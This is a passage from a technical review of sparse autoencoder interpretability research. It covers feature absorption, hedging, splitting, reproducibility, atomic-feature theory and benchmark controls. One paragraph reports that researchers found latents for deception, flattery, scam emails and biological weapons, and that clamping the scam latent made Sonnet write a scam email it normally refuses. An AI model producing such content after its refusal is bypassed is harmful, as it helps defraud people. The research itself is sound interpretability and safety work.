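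Ablating a latent, which means setting it to zero where it is naturally active, is a better test of that. The team asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active latent in turn and measured how much this reduced Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A person would use these concepts to work out the answer. The five were not simply the most active latents, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th.

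The researchers then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents mattered again, but the California and Los Angeles ones had little effect, as one would expect if Sonnet uses them only for location. The researchers admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents described only the input or the output, with no visible intermediate steps.

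The dictionaries also contained latents for deception, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. When the team clamped the scam latent to a high value, Sonnet wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write. They cautioned that a model needs to represent lying to understand stories about liars, so finding such a latent does not show that the model lies. They also had not shown that any of these latents was useful for safety.

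### What the dictionaries missed

Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. To find out why, the team searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text.

The team found, as a rough rule, that a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was somewhat rarer than one token in 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

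A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The rule also means that the list of latents depends on the dictionary's size and training text as well as on Sonnet. The team could not separate the influence of the SAE's training text from that of Sonnet's because the two were very similar.

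They listed several other limits:

- They had no principled measure of success. The training loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, which only stand in for what they wanted, and they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents matched Sonnet's own computation.
- They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With their methods, finding all of them in every layer would take more computing power than training Sonnet had.
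- Some features may be spread over several layers, and an SAE halfway through the model cannot see what later layers contribute.
- Features may also be in superposition across attention heads, which these dictionaries do not address.

### The missing curve detectors

Some of the features a dictionary finds in InceptionV1, the image network in *Zoom In*, can be checked against earlier work, because researchers had already studied the network's curve-detecting neurons in great detail. Those neurons don't cover every angle. If the network stores more features than it has neurons, a dictionary might find the missing detectors.

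Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested the curve latents on drawn curves of many angles and sizes. Some latents closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons. Others responded to several of the angles for which no such neuron existed.

Another neuron in the same layer responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The mixed latent's maximum activation fell, and those of the other two rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that how the neuron splits depends partly on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

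Gorton presented these results as early examples, not a systematic survey. They concern what activates the latents and do not show how later layers use them. Angle varies continuously, so an SAE with spare latents could also have filled the gaps by placing latents between existing detectors, even if the network had no separate features there.

### Proteins, medical records and cells

Biological databases and laboratory results can provide an outside check on the features SAEs find. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They found up to 2,548 latents per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds other molecules.

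*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* trained SAEs on normal proteins only, then compared their latents with laboratory measurements of how much function a protein loses when a mutation changes one of its amino acids. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a latent linked to a known function, the more function the protein lost. Since the SAEs had no access to the measurements, this agreement is much stronger evidence that the latents have biological meaning than a plausible label would be.

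Medical records make latents easy to mislabel. A latent that fires on reflux diagnoses will often fire for patients with gastritis, because many people have both. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and corrected for this overlap in a dictionary for the model.

For each latent, they calculated how often another condition should appear given the diagnoses that activate the latent. Suppose that 60% of a latent's total activation comes from reflux and 40% from stomach ulcers, and that gastritis accompanies 20% of reflux cases and 30% of ulcer cases. Gastritis should then accompany 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24% of the latent's activation. If it accompanies 60%, the latent responds to more than reflux and ulcers alone. This method revealed latents for combinations of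 illnesses, but also some that reflected how clinics had recorded their data.

The reconstructions explained over 99.7% of the variance and kept the transformer's top prediction the same at more than 98% of the positions tested. Antal and colleagues also trained the SAEs three times on the same transformer. Of the latents that fired often enough to compare, 53% reappeared in at least one other run. The rest might be real features that the other runs missed or products of a single run, and we cannot tell which from near-perfect reconstruction.

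*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined over 107,000 latents in Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. It matched between 29% and 59% of the latents to entries in biological databases, depending on the layer, but found little sign that the models had learned which genes control which others.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated latents in the same two models and recorded tens of thousands of effects on latents in later layers. These effects matched the direction of change seen in experiments that turn down individual genes in real cells only 56.4% of the time, barely above chance. Kendiukhov concluded that the models encode which genes tend to be active together, not which ones cause changes in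 others. A latent can therefore have a recognisable biological label and a measurable effect inside the model without revealing a cause in the cell. The poor match is not evidence against the dictionaries in particular, because an accurate account of a model would include the model's errors about cells.

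## How learned features split, absorb and mix

Dictionaries trained on the same layer learn different latents depending on their size, the sparsity setting and even the random starting weights. If the layer holds one definite list of features, the dictionaries should agree on that list, except for features that some of them are too small to include. The usual loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, and in several situations the wrong latents achieve a lower loss than the right ones.

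### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents. Two latents detect tokens that begin with L, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. Both are easy to interpret, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the purpose. Such splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

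Splitting can also happen when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with only two features, each producing a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The points are spread around the centre of each cloud, so a latent near a point can reconstruct it better than a latent at the centre can. More specific latents in a larger dictionary are therefore not evidence that the model makes the same distinctions.

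Makelov and colleagues also found a suspicious split in GPT-2 Small. On sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack, at least ten latents together represented a single two-valued property, the position of the names. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

### Absorption

Absorption, as when a golden-retriever latent fires in place of the dog latent, lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy. Shi and colleagues show why with two perpendicular features of strength 1, w₁ for "starts with S" and w₂ for "short". The word "short" has both features, so its activation is w₁ + w₂, while other words that start with S have the activation w₁.

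The obvious dictionary has one latent along each feature. But suppose the second latent's direction is w₂ + δw₁ instead, and the first latent's encoder weights are w₁ − δw₂, so that its value on "short" is only 1 − δ. The reconstruction of "short" is then

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

which is exact for any δ between 0 and 1. The latents' values add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" latent is silent on "short". Keeping every direction at length one doesn't remove the incentive, because the total still falls from 2 to about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the K places for another latent.

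This example has as many dimensions as features, so absorption does not require superposition. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not rule out absorption here either, because it requires an input that contains "short" without "starts with S", and no such input can exist. In a toy model with four features and four latents, Chanin and colleagues recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When they made one feature occur only together with another, absorption appeared in the latents for those two features but not in the other two.

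They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe for each letter as a comparison. In one layer 3 dictionary, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A different latent, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent usually does.

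Ablating the "short" latent made the model much less likely to name the correct letter, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had this effect. The model was therefore using the absorbed letter information, and anyone relying on the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 35% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly, and they were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure is deliberately strict, counting a case only if no general latent activates and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. But it relies on hand-chosen thresholds, covers only first letters, and stops working after layer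 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token.

Absorption is hard to notice because the inputs that activate a latent most strongly can all fit its label. A latent for deceptive text could likewise fail to activate on some deceptive texts, and finding those failures would require a separate list of deceptive texts.

### Hedging

Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but causes hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when a dictionary has too few latents, each latent tends to pick up pieces of other features correlated with its own. Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, hedging comes from the squared error.

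One example has two perpendicular features and a single latent. The first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it reconstructs that feature perfectly and misses the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. If it tilts 17 degrees toward the second feature, the error falls to about 0.07, which is the minimum when the encoder weights equal the latent's direction and there are no biases. A sparsity penalty doesn't correct the tilt, because the second feature never occurs without the first and the tilted latent therefore fires no more often than an untilted one.

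If the features are negatively correlated, the latent picks up a negative component of the second feature instead. If they are independent, the latent learns the first feature correctly. If they merely tend to occur together, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent hedging.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If the old latents had included parts of features that lacked their own latents, adding the new latents should shift the old ones' directions along the new ones'. The shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even in the largest dictionaries tested, with 65,536 latents, it was greater than random directions would produce. In one case, a new latent learned to detect stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent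 that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets and other files.

The Matryoshka design reduces absorption, but its small inner dictionaries increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore made the two errors partly cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each dictionary's loss at about three quarters of the next larger one's improved several benchmark scores. But the right balance differs between features, so no single weight can remove both errors.

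Shi and colleagues note that if a language model merges correlated features, as some of Elhage and colleagues' toy models did, a latent for the merged pair accurately describes the model. A mixed latent is a mistake only if the model keeps the features apart, and reconstruction error alone cannot show whether it does.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can learn mixtures of features if its L0 is set too low or too high. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on a toy model with an average of 11 active features. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With L0 set to 5, it mixed correlated features in every latent, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. With L0 set to 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures. In a model with an average of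 two active features, setting L0 slightly too low, at 1.8, was enough to cause mixing.

When L0 is too low, the SAE can't activate a latent for every feature in the input. Much as in hedging, it reduces the error by combining features that often occur together into a single latent. When L0 is too high, the sparsity limit no longer excludes wrong dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, like the one with three latents for two features.

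These results suggest that L0 has a correct value, although researchers often treat it as a matter of taste, trading accuracy against simplicity. Nobody knows the correct value for a language model, but Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider many common dictionaries too sparse. Synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues showed that the right L0 is not enough by itself.

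### Do the same latents come back?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They found that the resulting dictionaries contained substantially different latents. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one and checked whether the encoder weights and the directions gave the same pairs.

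The share of latents that match between dictionaries varies widely across studies. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the latents in one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent direction in the other. That share is far higher than in the dictionaries for medical records, but the studies differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule, so these figures are not estimates of a common rate.

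Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), also reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents were mostly rare and responded to superficial properties of the text. But groups of them tended to fill the same small subspaces in every run. This suggests that the runs recover the same information but split it into different directions. If so, describing one unstable latent may reveal little about the model, even though the subspace as a whole is real.

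Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents are basic units. They first copied latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding all the latents that were unlike any in the smaller dictionary reduced the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variation among the directions, using about four latents for each. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues cite a related example in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

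Such composite latents would form because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents Einstein than when separate latents represent each of his properties. The breakdown may not match the model's own units, however. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variation unexplained, and Leask and colleagues did not test whether the parts predicted activations or the effects of interventions.

Too little training data might also explain some of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs of four designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. At both sizes, the SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the reference. Some SAEs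 trained on less data did better than the reference on tests of absorption and of how well a written description predicts a latent's activity.

More data therefore makes latents more reproducible, and a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that they are. But more data may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same latents and that training finds one of them. If two different dictionaries achieve the same lowest loss, no amount of data will favour one over the other.

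### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single correct dictionary is compatible with most of this instability. (They also proved the k² log d bound for linear readouts.) They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most k feature directions from a fixed list of d, with nonnegative strengths, and that different codes always produce clearly different activations. They call the features on this list atomic.

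Under these assumptions, their first theorem shows that if the data vary enough within every combination of k features, no other dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer than k latents at a time. It also shows that any dictionary with fewer than d latents must use at least 2k of them on some input. Earlier theorems, such as Hillar and Sommer's, fixed both the number of latents and the number active at once. This one also covers dictionaries with fewer latents or fewer active at once.

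The second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer latents than features, which is probably the usual case. Let the features be in order of frequency, with p₁ the share of inputs on which the most common one is active. A dictionary with n latents, at most k of them active, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, must contain a close match for every feature i with

pᵢ ≥ C(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + ⋯ + p_d)

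where C does not depend on n or d. The sum in brackets is the total frequency of the features that would be left out if the dictionary held only the n most common ones. As n grows, this sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

They illustrate it with a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for both. The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words are better if the two sometimes occur apart. The theorem correspondingly assumes that no feature always accompanies another.

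A third theorem allows general features that are always active when a more specific one is. For example, "starts with S" is always active when "short" is. The theorem guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, though their directions may differ from the features' directions. It is consistent with the absorption example because the two make different assumptions about feature strength. Peng and colleagues let the specific feature be stronger than the general one on some inputs, and full absorption would then require the general latent to take a negative value, which isn't allowed. In the absorption example, both features always had strength 1. Whether the theorem applies to a real model therefore depends on how the strengths of its features vary, which nobody has measured.

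Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs were trained on about 90 million texts, and K rose from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have counterparts in every larger one. If a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 counts as a match, 73% of the latents in the Google model's 4,096-latent dictionary had counterparts in every larger dictionary, as did 69% in the Nvidia model's. For the 32,768-latent dictionaries, the shares were 49% and 39%, even though latents needed matches in only two larger dictionaries.

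The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of training sets. Principal components matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the texts can't fully explain the matching latents.

The third prediction is that general latents lost to splitting should return as the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues checked this with word prefixes, countries and continents, and the classification of species. On average, the best single latent for a category matched it most closely in the two largest dictionaries, at general and specific levels alike. The latent for words beginning with "a" shows the predicted loss and return in the Google model. The table gives the share of words with each longer prefix on which it fires:

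| Latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

A dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for the whole family. With 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have absorbed part of the general direction. With 131,072, the dictionary has room for both the general latent and the specific ones. But the middle sizes also had a lower K, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised K there to match the largest dictionaries. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*.

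They explain composite latents in a similar way. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which has its own latent in the largest dictionary. On this view, Leask and colleagues could break latents into parts because their dictionary was too small or too sparse, and a better dictionary would have a separate latent for each part.

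### How much the reply explains

Peng and colleagues repeated the seed test on the Google model. The share of latents with a match under a different seed fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 latents to 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The recovery principle accounts for this decline, because a small dictionary contains mostly common features and a large one adds rarer ones, whose recovery is not guaranteed. Frequent latents were also much more likely than rare ones to have counterparts in all the larger dictionaries, though this link was weaker at the smallest sizes. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents are mostly rare.

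That is a good explanation of why some latents are stable, but it doesn't show that the others are features. Nearly half the latents in the 32,768-latent dictionary had no counterpart under another seed. The proven guarantee is also weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers roughly √n features, or about 360 for the largest dictionary, ignoring constants. Simulated data gave much higher recovery, but the theory doesn't predict how many latents should match in practice, so match rates of 26% and 59% would both be consistent with it.

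Matching is also a loose test of whether two latents are the same, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The hedged latent that tilted by 17 degrees would easily match the correct one. A latent that mixes the same features in two dictionaries could therefore also count as a match.

The other limitation is that Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings of whole texts, while most of the evidence for absorption, hedging and splitting comes from activations inside language models, where each token has its own vector. They name the residual stream as a natural next step. Their results also depend on K being close to the true number of active features. It is reasonable to expect from these results that large dictionaries with a suitable K will find many stable latents, but no one yet knows what K is suitable for a language model.

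### Circles and curves

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction, as step 1 of the argument does. The days of the week may be an exception. Engels and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found that GPT-2 Small and the larger Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. They also found circles for the months. A circle suits the days because it puts Sunday next to Monday and makes counting forward a rotation. But a position on a circle takes two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), so a single direction with a strength can't represent it.

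Engels and colleagues tested whether the circles matter by transferring only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This had most of the effect of transferring the whole layer's activation, so the subspace contains most of the relevant information. The result does not prove that the models calculate by rotation. GPT-2 Small also has clear circles, but it answered only eight of 49 questions about days correctly.

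The circle might also be made of several one-dimensional features. Prieto and colleagues (2026) made a similar circle by compressing 12 correlated features, such as one for each month, into a small space. Neighbouring months occur in similar contexts, so their directions end up close together. You can't tell from a plot of the activations whether the circle is a ring of separate features or one circular feature.

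More recent studies have found other curved shapes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to track the number of characters in a line, and found that it represented the count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Each latent covered a stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) examined how SAEs of five designs represent such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs spread each curve over many more latents than were needed to span its subspace, and each latent responded most strongly to one region of the curve. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

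If a model represents a curve as one object, there is no correct number of latents for it. A larger dictionary can always cut the curve into shorter pieces, and dictionaries trained from different seeds can cut it in different places. This would produce splitting and instability even with unlimited data and the right L0. Researchers would then have to look for groups of latents that together cover a curve. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, statistics on which latents fire together identified the groups for colours, days and temperatures, but similarity between the latents' directions did not.

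Peng and colleagues reply that curves can arise from single directions whose strengths are correlated. From their largest dictionary for the Google model, they took 12 latents that respond to dates and eight that respond to colours. The values of these latents alone reproduced the curved arrangement of the 366 calendar dates and of 374 colours, so a curve does not prove that step 1 is false. But they chose the latents by hand, and their dictionary can represent activations only as sums of single directions, so this cannot show that the model itself divides colour into eight directions.

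## Whether high scores show that a dictionary found real features

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they test the dictionary on tasks that should be easy if its latents match real features. A high score is good evidence only if a dictionary whose latents match no real features would score much lower. Several studies have tested this by randomizing part of the dictionary or the whole language model.

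### The standard tests

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight measures. The three that matter most here each test latents for a different property.

Automated interpretability tests whether a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. Bricken and colleagues ran this kind of test with Claude. Korznikov and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 100 test passages for each latent, half of which activate it. Their score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

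Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a handful, can detect a known concept, such as whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a doctor. Researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a simple classifier on that latent alone and measure its accuracy on new texts, where random guessing would score 0.5.

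SAEBench measures causal editing with a test called RAVEL, which checks whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. Researchers use a learned mask to choose which latent values for "Paris" to replace with those for "Tokyo". If the latents separate country from language, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

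Two further measures use classifiers instead of the model's own answers. Spurious correlation removal starts with a profession classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors were men. Researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy the classifier regains on balanced examples. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and check whether this harms that classifier more than it harms the classifiers for other professions.

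According to Shi and colleagues, SAEBench compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, and their ranking depended on the measure. Among dictionaries with 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design came first on five of the eight measures, although it was only average at trading accuracy against sparsity. Dictionaries also beat single neurons and principal components on probing and interpretability, but those are weak baselines, and beating them does not show that the latents are features.

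### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three versions in which training could not freely change the latents. The table gives averages over three runs for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160.

| Version | What training could still change | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
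|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder and biases; directions stay random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | Encoder and biases; directions stay within 37 degrees of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Directions and thresholds; encoder weights stay random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

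Korznikov and colleagues summarise the controls as nearly tying with the fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, the controls' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the nearly frozen one. No single control did that well on everything. The frozen encoder was much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The controls therefore did not match the fully trained SAEs, but the differences are surprisingly small.

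A test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps explain the frozen decoder's good scores. Chanin shuffled the directions in a published Gemma Scope dictionary among its latents, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but had an unrelated direction. The five-latent probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because neither test uses the directions. The score for causal editing, which does use them, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

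The frozen decoder's results on probing and interpretability therefore show that an encoder can learn to fire on recognisable inputs even when its latents' directions are random. They do not show that an entirely untrained dictionary would do as well. Chanin tested one with random weights throughout and only the threshold tuned to give the usual L0. It scored 0.74 on five-latent probing and 0.69 on interpretability, clearly below the real dictionary but far above 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a possible reason for such high scores: among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will happen to track almost any concept.

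Editing is harder to explain away, since the nearly frozen decoder did as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that random directions confined to 37 degrees of movement have practically no chance of reaching a given feature's direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But a latent can be useful without getting all the way there. Suppose that its starting direction v₀ is perpendicular to a feature's direction w, as random directions nearly are in such a large space. The direction

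0.8v₀ + 0.6w

has length one and stays within the limit, yet its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. "Nearly frozen" thus leaves room for a good deal of learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried a tighter limit, keeping each latent's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.95 or above. By the same calculation, a latent could reach a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its start. The editing score was still 0.68. A dictionary whose directions are mostly random can therefore do well on this test, as long as training can adjust the rest of the dictionary. At the two other sites, a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, every version scored about 0.5 on editing, so the test was hardly able to separate good dictionaries from bad ones.

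Ordinary training may resemble these controls. One fully trained JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Its final explained variance was 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs get much of their accuracy from small adjustments to random directions. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

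### Dictionaries for random transformers

The opposite control is to train the whole SAE normally, but on an untrained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping each weight matrix's original mean and variance. In another, they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. In a third, they used Pythia's weights from before training.

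They also needed a case where interpretability should fail, so they took the trained Pythia models and replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The activations then carried no information about the text.

The interpretability test resembled the one above, except that the judge saw passages with some tokens marked and decided whether the marked tokens activate the latent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version.

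A random transformer can produce readable latents because its input already has structure. Each token has its own vector, and these vectors may themselves be sparse sums of feature directions. If the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is mostly zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse values. An SAE can find these directions even though the transformer has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear layers make their inputs look sparser than they were. They left open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

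The latents from the two kinds of model differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed low, which means that many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Such latents get high interpretability scores because a description like "fires on the word 'river'" is easy to write and check. The average score does not distinguish them from latents for abstract concepts, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

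### Tests that the controls fail

Some tests separate trained dictionaries from the controls more clearly. Probing with five latents instead of one widens the gap between the trained SAE and the best control slightly, from 0.03 to 0.05 in the table above. As a share of the trained SAE's score, the gap widened in five of the six combinations of design and site that Korznikov and colleagues tested, and narrowed in the other. With five latents, this share ranged from 3.0% to 7.9%. Training seems to help groups of latents cover a concept together, but the advantage is small.

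*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a stricter test. It uses GPT-2 Small and a task called indirect object identification, with sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. Researchers know which properties of these sentences determine the answer, such as the names and their order, so they can check whether editing only a few latents changes GPT-2's answer in the same way as swapping in an activation from a sentence with different names. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with a decoder frozen at random values did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

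This seems to conflict with the nearly frozen decoder's editing scores, but those come from RAVEL, which learns a mask over the whole dictionary, whereas the GPT-2 test limits how many latents researchers may edit. Enough random directions can be combined to approximate almost any edit, but when only a few are allowed, the directions themselves have to be right. In addition, the GPT-2 control was fully frozen, and the fully frozen decoder did poorly on RAVEL too.

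Board games provide the clearest contrast. A transformer that learns to predict legal chess moves from records of games has to keep track of the board, and the rules determine what is on every square. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, scored dictionaries against these known properties of the board. Their coverage score measures how well a single latent with a threshold can classify each property. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights.

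The contrast was even greater on a second measure. Karvonen and colleagues selected latents that were right at least 95% of the time when they fired, and used them to reconstruct the boards of new games. Dictionaries for the trained transformer scored 0.85, and those for the random one scored 0.01.

A random network does well on text because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a rare concept in language often goes with a particular rare word, so even a random network passes it on. It does badly on chess because the latest move reveals little about the rest of the board, and a network has to combine all the earlier moves to determine where the pieces are. A dictionary that finds board properties must therefore have picked up something the transformer computed.

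But linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.98 on both measures. The information was available along single directions, but the best dictionaries found less than half of it by the coverage measure. Probes trained on labels also beat every SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, though by a much smaller margin.

Even a chess score needs checking, because dictionaries scored 0.52 on reconstruction in an early layer where probes found little information about the board. The score fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, whose positions one can guess without following the game. According to Shi and colleagues, language-model benchmarks seem to have no equivalent of this check.

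### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin also examined whether the tests in SAEBench are reliable enough to compare dictionaries. The audit covered six evaluations: the five described above and a larger version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 data sets instead of five. It asked three questions of them:

- How much does the score of one fixed dictionary change when only the evaluation's random seed changes?
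- On synthetic data with known features, do better dictionaries score higher?
- Does the score improve as an SAE trains, and can it tell different SAEs apart?

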